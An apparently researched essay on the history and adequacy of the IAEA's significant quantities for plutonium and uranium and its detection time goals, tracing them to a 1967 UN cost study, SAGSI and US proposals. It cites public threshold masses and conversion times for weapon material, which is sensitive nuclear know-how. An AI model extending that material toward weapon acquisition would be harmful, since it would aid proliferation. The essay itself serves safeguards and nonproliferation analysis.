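# How the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and uranium were set, and whether they are adequate

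## What a significant quantity is and how inspectors use it

A significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot rule out the possibility of making one nuclear explosive device. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments have not moved material from them into weapons. These quantities determine how large a loss inspectors try to be able to detect, and a separate time limit for each kind of material determines how soon they should detect it.

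For example, on 30 July 2025, some weeks after Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had interrupted inspections, the agency wrote to the Iranian government that verification of Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was overdue. The letter explained that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one SQ of this material within one month. The IAEA (2025) reported the letter to its Board of Governors, the body of member states that oversees it. The agency did not need evidence of a theft to send the letter, because the quantity involved and the time that had passed were sufficient grounds.

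### Plutonium, uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. These isotopes have the same number of protons in the nucleus but different numbers of neutrons. A neutron of any speed can split a uranium-235 nucleus, which then releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei and keep a chain reaction going. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so nearly all natural uranium is useless for a bomb.

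Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. It is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by the tiny difference in their mass. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. The IAEA classifies enriched uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20 percent or above as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

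Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in reactors when a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The plutonium is then in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and a reprocessing plant must separate it chemically before it can be used in a weapon.

A government that wants weapon material therefore needs either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant, unless it can get material that others have already made. This bottleneck makes inspection worthwhile. Nuclear material is also unusually easy to track. The IAEA (1983) wrote in *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* that inspectors can detect most nuclear materials easily and measure them accurately, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases and bacteria.

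The agency sorts the nuclear material it inspects by how close it is to being usable in a weapon. Direct-use material, such as plutonium, HEU and uranium-233 (an isotope that reactors make from thorium), can be made into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Plutonium in spent fuel also counts as direct-use, although extracting it would take more time and effort. Indirect-use material, such as natural uranium, LEU and thorium, must first be enriched or irradiated in a reactor.

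### A promise with two undefined terms

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, gave the agency the task of running safeguards, which are the accounting checks, seals, cameras and inspections that verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. For its first decade or so, the agency applied them mostly to particular reactors and shipments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, requires every party except the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities and not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. All parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

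Each of these other states then signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's Board approved the model for these agreements, usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, in April 1971. In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements in force, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an article by Egypt's elbalad.news on the agency's annual safeguards statement. Of those, 138 also had an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for activities a state has not declared.

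Paragraph 28 of the model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), states the aim of this work. Inspectors should achieve "timely detection" whenever a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or to an unknown purpose, and the prospect of being caught early should deter states from trying. The model ends with definitions of nineteen terms, but "significant quantities" and "timely detection" are not among them. The list does give a precise definition of an "effective kilogram", which weights uranium by the square of its enrichment.

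So the IAEA had to set the numbers afterwards, which it did in the 1970s with help from outside advisers. It needed four: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion and the probability of a false alarm. In 1983 the IAEA said these numbers "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that whoever selects them has to weigh policy as well as technical factors.

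### The current values

The binding agreements refer to significant quantities, but the values in use today appear in the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary*, which the IAEA (2022) last revised for the fiftieth anniversary of the first comprehensive agreements. According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status.

| Material | Category | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
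| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 t of thorium |

The kilograms in the uranium rows count only the uranium-235, not the total uranium. One SQ of HEU is about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, but 125 kg at 20 percent. For LEU enriched to 5 percent, as used in power reactors, 75 kg of uranium-235 means 1.5 tonnes of uranium. For natural uranium, it means roughly ten tonnes.

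The amount of uranium that makes one SQ also drops abruptly at 20 percent enrichment, from about 377 kg at 19.9 percent to 125 kg at 20 percent. Nothing in the physics changes that abruptly. A larger figure for indirect-use material is reasonable, since a diverter would still have to enrich it and would not recover all of the uranium-235, but the position and size of the step are conventions.

The 8 and 25 kg figures come from estimates of a "threshold amount", the mass of weapon-grade material needed for one device, including manufacturing losses. Those estimates assumed plutonium with more than 95 percent plutonium-239 and uranium with more than 90 to 95 percent uranium-235. When the agency turned them into SQs, it kept the weights but relaxed the composition. As a result, 8 kg of plutonium from long-burned power reactor fuel, which has a much poorer mix of isotopes, counts as one SQ, just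 as 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium does. This makes the rule simple to apply, and it errs on the side of caution for lower-grade material.

The significant quantity (SQ) is set at one bomb's worth of material because IAEA safeguards exist chiefly to verify that governments are not acquiring weapons. Much smaller amounts of plutonium can matter to a country's own guard force, which protects against thieves and terrorists, if only because plutonium is toxic. The IAEA conceded that the political importance of a missing SQ varies by country. It could have serious repercussions in one country and much less serious ones in another, and it would hardly matter in a state that already has an arsenal.

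### Not a critical mass, and not a minimum for a bomb

People often mistake the SQ for one of two other quantities. The first is the critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement. Physics determines the critical mass, whereas the SQ is a planning figure that allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and manufacturing. In 1983 the IAEA warned against confusing the two, and it repeats the warning in its current glossary.

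The second confusion is harder to clear up. Newspapers and even specialists describe the SQ as the amount, or the least amount, that a bomb requires. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, objects to both descriptions. Moore's occasion was an article by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which glossed the SQ as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-type weapon. Moore's counterexample is that the United States Department of Energy, working from different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. (Moore's article reproduces the glossary's table with a slip: it has uranium-233 in the HEU and LEU rows, where the glossary has uranium-235.)

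Moore is right about how the number functions, but the IAEA's wording makes the mistake easy to make. If a bomb cannot be ruled out with 8 kg, it cannot be ruled out with 9 kg or 20 kg either, so the definition picks out one particular amount only if that amount is the smallest for which a bomb cannot be ruled out. A reader who takes the definition at face value will conclude that anything under 8 kg is too little for a bomb, which the Department of Energy plainly does not believe. It is safer to read 8 kg as the loss the IAEA has decided to design its checks around, whether or not it should have chosen a smaller amount.

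### What inspectors do with the number

The IAEA has traditionally had a two-part inspection goal at each plant. The quantity part is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more over an accounting period, and that the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. The timeliness part is to be able to conclude that nobody removed one SQ in a single action, called an abrupt diversion, during the year. Since the early 2000s the agency has moved towards plans tailored to each country, but it still uses the SQ in them, defining an "acquisition path" as the steps by which a state could obtain one SQ in metallic form.

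Under the IAEA's criteria, how often inspectors visit depends mainly on how long a state would need to turn a given material into weapon parts, which does not change with the SQ. Moore's claim that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often therefore looks too simple. A smaller SQ would first affect the quantity part of the inspection goal, because inspectors would have to check more items and take more samples to be equally sure of noticing the smaller loss.

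When nuclear material comes in solid, numbered pieces, inspectors check it mostly by counting. A spent fuel assembly from an ordinary power reactor holds at most about half an SQ of plutonium, so an inspector who can account for every assembly will notice a loss much smaller than 8 kg. An assembly for a typical research reactor contains no more than 400 grams of HEU.

Plants that process powder, liquid or gas are another matter, because nobody can count a powder. There the inspectors rely on a material balance, which works like a bank statement. The operator measures everything on site at the start of a period, records all that comes in and goes out, and measures everything again at the end. The difference between what the records imply and what the staff actually find is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

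$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

Here $P_B$ is the opening stock, $X$ the receipts and other increases, $Y$ the shipments and other decreases, and $P_E$ the closing stock.

A hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder. In January the staff measure 40.0 kg of plutonium on site. Over the year they receive 200.0 kg and ship 190.0 kg, so the plant should hold 50.0 kg. In December they stop the process, clean out the equipment, measure again and find 49.2 kg. The 0.8 kg difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF).

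Every measurement has an error, and the errors add up over a year of weighing and sampling. For a plant of this type, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about half a percent when the operator closes the balance, which on 200 kg is around 1 kg. A gap of 0.8 kg is therefore within the range expected when nothing is missing. For the same reason, the plant might find 50.6 kg in another year and report a MUF of minus 0.6 kg, an apparent gain. If the staff found only 42.0 kg, the MUF would be 8.0 kg, a whole SQ and about eight times the expected error, which is too large to attribute to measurement error. This would still not prove a diversion, since plutonium also collects in pipes and filters, where it is difficult to measure, but the operator and the state would have to find out where the material went.

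The accuracy of the material unaccounted for (MUF) calculation depends on figures that the operator supplies through the government the IAEA is there to check. Inspectors therefore compare the plant's records with the state's reports, weigh containers themselves and take samples for analysis in the agency's own laboratories. In a plant that holds only countable items, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem, often a bookkeeping mistake, that someone has to investigate.

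A material balance that closes once a year can reveal small losses that have continued for months, but it cannot give prompt warning if 8 kg disappears overnight. For that, the agency uses what INFCIRC/153 calls containment and surveillance: seals on containers that nobody needs to open, cameras over storage ponds, and extra inspections between the yearly stocktakings. The number of nuclear facilities and other locations where the IAEA carried out checks rose from more than 1,300 in 2024 to more than 1,400 in 2025. In 2025 its inspectors kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

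## How the 8 kg and 25 kg figures were set between 1967 and 1977

The 8 and 25 kg figures are older than the inspections that depend on them. The IAEA's 1983 booklet cites a single source for the threshold amounts, United Nations document A/6858. That report is dated 6 October 1967, more than two years before the NPT came into force, and was published the next year as *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (1968). The General Assembly had asked what a nuclear war would do and how getting nuclear weapons would affect a country's security and budget, but had not asked about inspections.

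Secretary-General U Thant gave the job to twelve experts, who met three times in 1967 and signed a unanimous text in their personal capacities. Four came from countries with nuclear weapons: Bertrand Goldschmidt of the French Atomic Energy Commission, the Soviet official Vasily Emelyanov, the British government's chief scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman, and John Palfrey, a law professor at Columbia University in New York. The others came from Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Norway, Poland and Sweden.

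### Two sentences in a cost estimate

The masses appear in the last annex, "Basic costs of nuclear warheads", because the experts needed them to estimate what a bomb would cost. They discussed the cost of the material for pages but gave each mass in a single sentence. They estimated that a warhead of about twenty kilotons, roughly the yield they gave for the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, would take some 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium or some 8 kg of plutonium that was 95 percent plutonium-239. Elsewhere in the annex they described uranium for weapons as usually 90 to 95 percent uranium-235.

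Both sentences cite reference 4, which is listed as "A Swedish study made for the purpose of this document", with no author, title or date. The entries for the studies supplied by Poland and France also lack these details. Both figures therefore rest on the Swedish study, and the annex gives no other source for either. One of the twelve experts, Martin Fehrm, ran the Research Institute of Swedish National Defence, so the study may have come from there, but nothing in the annex confirms it.

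The Swedish study estimated the cost of making 40, 80 or 160 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, which is enough for five, ten or twenty bombs at 8 kg each. These round numbers of bombs suggest that the 8 kg figure was an assumption of the study rather than a finding.

The United Nations experts wrote that military secrecy severely limited what had been published about assembling warheads, and that the Swedish figures probably covered only fairly crude testing of a single type. Experts from four weapon states signed the report, but this is only weak evidence that the masses were not wildly wrong, since secrecy rules would have kept anyone who knew better from correcting them.

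The experts had little reason to argue about whether 8 kg of plutonium per bomb was too high, because a rough figure was good enough for their purpose. They priced a "modest" nuclear force of 100 warheads, 30 to 50 bombers and 50 missiles at about $1,700 million over ten years. The warheads accounted for $200 million of that, and the plutonium in them for about $150 million. Halving the plutonium per bomb would have cut the total by at most $75 million, or about 4 percent. It would not have changed their conclusion that only about six countries, besides the five that already had nuclear weapons, could afford such a force without shifting a major part of their technical resources away from civilian work.

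The experts left uranium-233 out of the annex because they knew of no weapon that had used it. Yet the IAEA's list of threshold amounts includes 8 kg of uranium-233, with the same footnote citing A/6858. That figure must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from a simple analogy with plutonium.

### What the threshold amount assumes

When the IAEA explained its threshold amounts in 1983, it attached conditions that the UN experts had not spelled out, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. The experts had referred only to the material one warhead would require, which may or may not cover losses. Neither they nor the IAEA gave a loss rate, so readers cannot calculate how much of the 8 kg the agency thinks ends up in the device, or how the figure would change for a workshop that wasted less.

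The assumed bomb-maker is a government building its first weapon. Thomas Shea, then a senior officer in the IAEA's safeguards department, gave the fullest statement of this reasoning in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* (1999). He wrote that the IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium enough for a state's first weapon, after allowing for process losses and for the cautious design a state would choose if it could not test.

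Shea gives a sensible reason for picking 8 kg, but it does not match the source. The UN experts assumed that the new nuclear power would test its weapons, and they budgeted for this using Swedish estimates of $12 million for one underground test and $15 million for four. A tested weapon and an untested first weapon are different engineering problems, but the same 8 kg is now used for both. Shea's reasoning looks like a later justification for a number that the agency already had.

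The IAEA also set aside the advanced techniques available to nuclear-weapon states. It acknowledged in a footnote that these could "significantly" reduce the threshold amount, but called them "special cases that need not be considered here" without explaining why.

Allowing for losses and assuming a novice who designs cautiously both raise the number, and excluding advanced techniques removes the low estimates. Someone drawing up a budget in 1967 would have thought this prudent, because a high estimate of the material guards against running out of money. For an inspector, a higher number is less cautious, because the checks may then miss a larger loss. Shea's "conservative" describes the bomb-maker's caution, but a cautious bomb-maker is a lenient assumption for an inspector to make. Inspectors who wanted to be cautious would assume a competent adversary who wastes little.

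The wording also changed. The experts estimated how much material a warhead as powerful as those of 1945 would need, whereas the SQ is the amount for which the IAEA cannot rule out a nuclear device of any power. An estimate of what a typical builder would use is a poor way to set that amount.

There is still a reasonable case for basing the figures on a novice. As Shea explains, comprehensive safeguards exist to alert the world before a state acquires its *first* weapon, so the relevant state is one with no experience. A figure based on what American or Soviet laboratories could do would assume a skill that, as far as anyone knew, none of the inspected states had. But the states without nuclear weapons varied widely in technical ability. By the end of 1982 they included 39 NPT members with significant nuclear activities, among them Japan, Canada and West Germany, which had experienced engineers.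 The agency applied one number to these countries and to every less industrialised state, and chose it to fit the beginners.

The IAEA has remarked that nobody can deduce these parameters from axioms. Physics determines how much plutonium will sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement, but setting the parameters also requires an assumption about the bomb maker's technical capabilities.

### The older unit, the effective kilogram

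The IAEA did already have a way of comparing nuclear materials. Its 1971 model agreement defines the effective kilogram, in which a kilogram of plutonium simply counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the rule is

$$E = m \times e^2$$

where $m$ is the weight of the uranium in kilograms and $e$ is the enrichment written as a fraction. Weaker materials have fixed multipliers: 0.0001 for natural uranium, and 0.00005 for thorium and for uranium depleted to 0.5 percent or less.

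Squaring the enrichment makes the number of effective kilograms fall steeply as enrichment decreases. A hundred kilograms of uranium counts as 81 effective kilograms at 90 percent enrichment, 4 at 20 percent and 0.25 at 5 percent. Some steep drop is reasonable, because uranium at low enrichment is much further from being usable in a weapon than its uranium-235 content alone would suggest.

The effective kilogram was used to ration inspectors' time. Under the model agreement, for example, a plant that holds or handles no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. This use only requires the unit to rank materials sensibly, and its definition does not refer to the amount needed for a bomb. By the UN figures, 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment and 8 kg of plutonium are each supposed to make one warhead, yet the uranium counts as about 20 effective kilograms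 and the plutonium as 8. The IAEA had promised to detect the diversion of "significant quantities", but it could not use this unit to determine how much was significant.

### SAGSI takes up the question

The job of setting the figures went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). The best public account of its origins is a transcript, *Briefing by Carl Bennett on Forthcoming Meeting of Standing Advisory Group* (1977), in which the group's American member spoke to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in December 1977. Bennett described the group as largely a Japanese idea. Japan had then signed the NPT but not ratified it, and he said that creating SAGSI was one of its conditions for ratifying. Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese safeguards specialist, had argued in a paper of the early 1970s that a committee of experts should interpret the technical passages of the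 model agreement, which the negotiators had left open because so many nations were involved.

Bennett said Japan's motive was to be able to assure its public that its deal was "not one whit different than anybody else's". Japan also wanted the group to report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Director General objected, and SAGSI reported to him instead. SAGSI first met in December 1975, and Japan ratified the treaty in 1976.

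This origin probably influenced the numbers. A body that exists partly to guarantee equal treatment is unlikely to recommend one significant quantity for Japan and another for a country with a single research reactor, even though a bomb-maker in Japan might well need less material.

SAGSI had ten members at first. Jon Jennekens of Canada was chairman, and Imai was a member. Bennett also named Fred Brown of England, a Mr Gupta, a Frenchman called Guillet from the nuclear centre at Marcoule, and a member from India. Rudolf Rometsch, who headed the agency's inspectorate, was SAGSI's non-voting scientific secretary. The members met in closed session, without advisers or diplomats, for a week at a time about twice a year.

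John Carlson, an Australian official who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, stresses in *SAGSI* that members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. He adds that their governments have to consent to the appointment and that most members belong to the safeguards establishment at home. Bennett was typical in having both independence and government ties. The US Department of Energy paid his salary and the IAEA paid his travel. Early in 1976 he had asked for regular meetings with officials from the interested agencies in Washington because he wanted to know the American position, though he did not consider himself bound by it.

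The agency's staff were having considerable trouble with the numbers and wanted SAGSI to begin with them. At their meeting in mid-1976, the members insisted on dealing first with the Safeguards Implementation Report, the agency's planned annual report on how well its inspections were working, because several of them thought that nothing would improve until the agency had to account for itself. That left little more than a year to work on the quantities. The physicist Thomas Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, writes that SAGSI considered the problem for several years before it submitted its values in 1977, but the group was only two years old at the end of 1977.

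SAGSI's discussions are not public. Its reports are confidential to the Director General and the agency's staff, and Carlson notes that not even the Board receives them. When the NRC released the Bennett transcript in 1980, it withheld everything from page 15 to the end on page 41. The options under consideration are known mainly from American papers written to influence the group.

### The American position and its critics

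The most detailed of these is a State Department cable of 23 October 1977. James Shea (not Thomas Shea of the IAEA) and Clifford Smith, two NRC office directors, attached it to a memorandum explaining to their commissioners why it had gone out without the NRC's clearance. Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, describe a hurried process. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which drafted the cable, missed its target of having it ready for a SAGSI meeting on 28 September. On 7 October the NRC's safeguards office suggested that the government write a report to support the proposed criteria. The other agencies thought there was no time, since talks in Europe were due to start on 25 October.

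According to Shea and Smith, when the cable was sent, nobody had done a formal analysis to arrive at the criteria or rigorously checked that they were consistent with each other.

The quantities the State Department proposed for plutonium, uranium-233, highly enriched uranium and thorium are the ones the IAEA uses today. For low-enriched uranium, it proposed 75 kg of uranium-235 but would have accepted 100 kg. It preferred to draw the line between high and low enrichment at 10 percent but would have accepted 20 percent.

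The position of that line greatly affects how large a loss inspectors must look for. With the line at 10 percent, they would have had to look for a loss of 250 kg of uranium enriched to 10 percent, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. With the line at 20 percent, they look for a loss of 750 kg, which contains 75 kg. The NRC staff wanted 20 percent because American domestic rules already used it and the cable contained no argument for anything else. The agency adopted that figure.

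Two other proposals would have changed how the quantities work. The cable proposed 8 kg as the most plutonium that could go missing from an entire country in a year without detection. In a country with many plants, this is much stricter than a limit of 8 kg per plant, which would allow smaller losses at each plant to add up to several times that amount. For single plants, the State Department proposed a second ceiling of 10 percent of the material the plant held or processed in a year, whichever was greater. A plant that handled 30 kg of plutonium would then have had a goal of 3 kg, less than half an SQ. The IAEA's published table of quantities has no such rule.

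The NRC staff had doubts about goal quantities. They thought the goals were useful for deciding how often to inspect and which cases to report to the Board, but worried that people would take them as permission and see smaller thefts as of no concern. In the staff's view, repeated small losses were exactly what safeguards should address. Some of the goals also seemed unreachable to them. They doubted that any country with a reprocessing plant handling 100 tonnes of fuel a year or more could meet the 8 kg figure.

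The State Department argued that the IAEA should base its goals on the risk and not relax them merely because inspectors could not yet meet them, since the shortfall would show where the agency needed money and research. The NRC staff replied that a goal should at least be achievable by some foreseeable means within a reasonable time, or it would discredit the idea of having goals at all. The IAEA in effect accommodated both arguments by keeping the SQ fixed at one bomb's worth and allowing for the practical limits of measurement in a separate figure, the inspection goal for each plant.

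The evidence does not support the conclusion that the United States chose the figures. An interagency plan that Lee Gossick sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Information Regarding Staff's Efforts to Obtain Information on Implementation of International Safeguards* (1978) records that the United States presented its views in October 1977 to the IAEA, to Euratom (the European Community's nuclear authority, which runs its own inspections) and to six governments, including those of Canada, Japan and Britain, which all had nationals on SAGSI. According to the plan, SAGSI's conclusions reflected some of these views but not all. The cable also reads in places like a reply to proposals already in circulation, since it says that a different figure would be acceptable too.

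### From weapon-grade metal to whole categories

The UN figures are for two specific metals that hardly any inspected plant holds. Inspectors encounter uranium at many enrichments and plutonium of many compositions, so the agency had to decide, for example, how much uranium counts as 25 kg when only half of it is uranium-235. It used different rules for uranium and plutonium.

For uranium, the SQ counts only the uranium-235, so the total weight of one SQ is 25 kg divided by the enrichment. The threshold amount was 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 to 95 percent, which contains 22.5 to 23.75 kg of uranium-235. Applying the same number to uranium-235 alone raised the quantity for weapon-grade uranium by 5 to 11 percent. This hardly matters in practice, given how rough the original figure was.

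The bigger simplification is at the low end of the enrichment range. As enrichment falls, a chain reaction needs more uranium-235 because there is more uranium-238 in the way, so keeping the figure at 25 kg of uranium-235 down to 20 percent makes the rule stricter for weaker material. A government would need more than 125 kg of 20 percent uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, to make a weapon without enriching it further. If it did enrich the uranium, it could recover nearly all of the 25 kg at weapon grade, which makes 125 kg a fair figure. But the IAEA classes this uranium as direct-use material, which it defines as needing no further enrichment.

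The agency counts all plutonium, whatever the mix of isotopes, whereas for uranium it counts uranium-235. Eight kilograms of plutonium contains 7.6 kg of plutonium-239 if the isotope makes up 95 percent of it, but 4.8 kg if the plutonium comes from long-burned reactor fuel and the share is, say, 60 percent. If the agency had counted only plutonium-239, one SQ of the second material would be 7.6 divided by 0.6, or about 12.7 kg, but it chose to leave the figure at 8 kg. Its one exception is for plutonium that is 80 percent or more plutonium-238, which states could already exempt from safeguards, according to the State Department's cable.

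The table sets out what these rules do across the range, with each SQ converted into the older unit.

| Material | Total weight of one SQ | In effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, 95 or 60 percent plutonium-239 | 8 kg | 8 |
| Uranium at 95 percent | 26.3 kg | 23.8 |
| Uranium at 90 percent | 27.8 kg | 22.5 |
| Uranium at 50 percent | 50 kg | 12.5 |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 125 kg | 5 |
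| Uranium at 19.9 percent | 377 kg | 14.9 |
| Uranium at 5 percent | 1,500 kg | 3.8 |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | 1 |
| Depleted uranium | 20 t | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 t | 1 |

For uranium enriched to 20 percent uranium-235 or plutonium containing 60 percent plutonium-239, one SQ is less than a bomb-maker would probably want if working directly from that material. Weapon-grade metal has no such margin, and the figure there depends entirely on the Swedish estimate and its assumption that a beginner would waste material. The SQ is therefore most lenient, relative to what a bomb needs, for the material in each category that is best suited to bombs.

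### Why 75 kg for low-enriched uranium

The UN experts had no figure for low-enriched uranium, since nobody makes a warhead of it. The 75 kg is the agency's own addition, and the IAEA's booklet does not derive it. The booklet does remark that 75 kg is the uranium-235 in about ten tonnes of natural uranium. (The exact content is nearer 71 kg.)

The model agreement had already used ten tonnes as a limit. It allows a state to have up to ten tonnes of natural uranium exempted from safeguards, and up to twenty tonnes each of thorium and of uranium depleted to 0.5 percent or less. Each of these amounts is exactly one effective kilogram, which is why the last three rows of the table all come to 1. In its cable, the State Department wanted one goal quantity of low-enriched uranium never to weigh more than 20 tonnes, and explained that this was the exemption limit for depleted uranium. The large tonnages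 in the IAEA's table therefore seem to come at least partly from exemption limits for small stocks, although they look like estimates of how much raw material goes into a bomb.

Enrichment losses explain only a small part of the threefold difference between the 75 kg and 25 kg figures. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium at 20 percent, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235, would yield 79 to 80 kg at 93.5 percent. That is about three SQs by the agency's count, because a plant starting from such rich material leaves very little uranium-235 behind. A plant starting from natural uranium typically leaves about a third of the uranium-235 behind, so 75 kg yields roughly 50 kg, or two SQs.

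The rest must be an allowance for the difficulty of using the material. How many kilograms to allow is a matter of judgement, and people disagreed. The NRC staff thought the quantity for low-enriched uranium was disproportionately small compared with the one for highly enriched uranium, while Cochran's calculation suggests it is large. A larger quantity makes sense if the concern is how hard the material is to use, and a smaller one if it is how many bombs the material could eventually supply. Washington also found 100 kg acceptable, so nobody seems to have regarded 75 kg, three times the quantity for highly enriched uranium, as more than a workable round figure.

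### Provisional guidelines

In 1977 SAGSI sent the agency's Director of Safeguards recommended values for all four numbers the agency needed. Cochran writes that SAGSI offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging the results, explicitly not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

The Board of Governors learned of the goals through the Safeguards Implementation Report for 1977 (GOV/1911). SAGSI had insisted on discussing the format of this annual report before it would turn to the numbers. According to Gossick, the first part of the report had reached Washington by the beginning of June 1978. The IAEA says it "presented" the goals to the Board. They did not become part of the safeguards agreements.

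In 1983 the IAEA still described the values as provisional and said it would use them until it developed better ones. The quantities in its 2022 glossary are the same.

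## How the time limits for detection were set

The model agreement calls for "timely" detection of significant quantities, so SAGSI had to recommend a time limit along with the masses. Detection is most useful before the missing material has become a weapon. The IAEA therefore started from the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. From that it derived the detection time, which is how quickly inspectors should notice the loss.

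### What conversion time measures

On SAGSI's advice, the IAEA adopted conversion times of seven to ten days for plutonium or HEU in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. In 1983 the agency called these figures "obviously rough approximations".

The estimates cover only the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts. They leave out the time needed to move the material to the plant beforehand and to assemble the device afterwards. In its current glossary, the IAEA also assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the work, and has built and tested all the device's non-nuclear parts.

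The 8 kg figure assumes a beginner who wastes material and designs cautiously, whereas the conversion time assumes a state that has prepared everything in advance. These assumptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a beginner could spend years preparing before touching any safeguarded material. But the agency does not seem to have explained why it was lenient about the mass and strict about the time.

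Estimated conversion times must be longer for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium than for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because a state must first reprocess the fuel or enrich the uranium further. The number of days depends mostly on how much preparation one assumes the state has already done.

Cochran, whose 2005 paper is the most detailed public critique of these time limits, checked the shortest estimate, seven to ten days, against the making of the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran worked out from production and shipping dates that Los Alamos must have finished the bomb's last uranium parts in nine days or less, which makes the estimate look reasonable for a well-prepared state today. Cochran was less satisfied with the estimate for spent fuel. A country with a reprocessing plant also handles already separated plutonium, and Cochran argued that in such a country the agency should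 use the shorter estimate for separated material instead.

The estimate for low-enriched uranium was about a year in 1983, but by 2005 Cochran was quoting the current range of three to twelve months. The glossary does not explain the change, though faster enrichment technology is a plausible reason. Cochran cites the physicist Marvin Miller, who noted that a centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours of starting up, while the older gaseous diffusion plants took months.

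### From two weeks to a month

SAGSI recommended only that the detection time have the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, which the IAEA interpreted as "a factor of one to three". For metal that a state could convert in seven to ten days, this permits any detection time from a week to a month. The choice within that range is a convention, but it matters a great deal, because a week is about as long as the conversion would take and a month is at least three times as long.

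In a November 1983 booklet, the IAEA gave its working goal for plutonium and HEU as two to three weeks, which it described as the upper end of SAGSI's range. In a technical booklet of January 1985, it gave the goal as "up to four weeks" for unirradiated plutonium and HEU. The 2001 edition of its glossary changed this to one month and listed three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel and one year for indirect-use material.

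So the agency relaxed its published goal in the fourteen months between the two booklets. It gave no specific reason, but in 1985 it explained that it set such goals "with their attainability in mind", adapted them to conditions at each plant and took account of the resources it had for safeguards. Limited money and staff are therefore the most likely explanation, since a visit every four weeks means 13 visits a year, compared with 17 to 26 for a visit every two or three weeks.

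The change may also be smaller than it looks, since "up to four weeks" does not exclude two. James Larrimore, a retired official who joined the agency's safeguards department in 1985, recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the agency kept the timeliness goals of the 1970s for 40 years, except the one for spent fuel. That is accurate if judged by SAGSI's permitted range, because a month is still within three times ten days. It does not fit the figure in the 1983 booklet, but the longer goal was already in print when Larrimore arrived.

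The table compares the glossary's current conversion times with the standard goals. The last column shows the goal divided by the conversion time, counting a month as 30 days.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Goal as a multiple of conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 3 to 4.3 |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 1.4 to 4.3 |
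| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 1 to 3 |
| Uranium below 20 percent, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 to 4 |

No detection goal is shorter than its corresponding conversion time. If a state worked at the fast end of the estimates, three of the four goals would be more than three times the conversion time, the most SAGSI allowed. Detection was originally meant to come before the material could become a weapon, but by the agency's own figures, the goals don't ensure this for any material unless the state works more slowly than the agency assumes.

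### Why a plant cannot take stock every ten days

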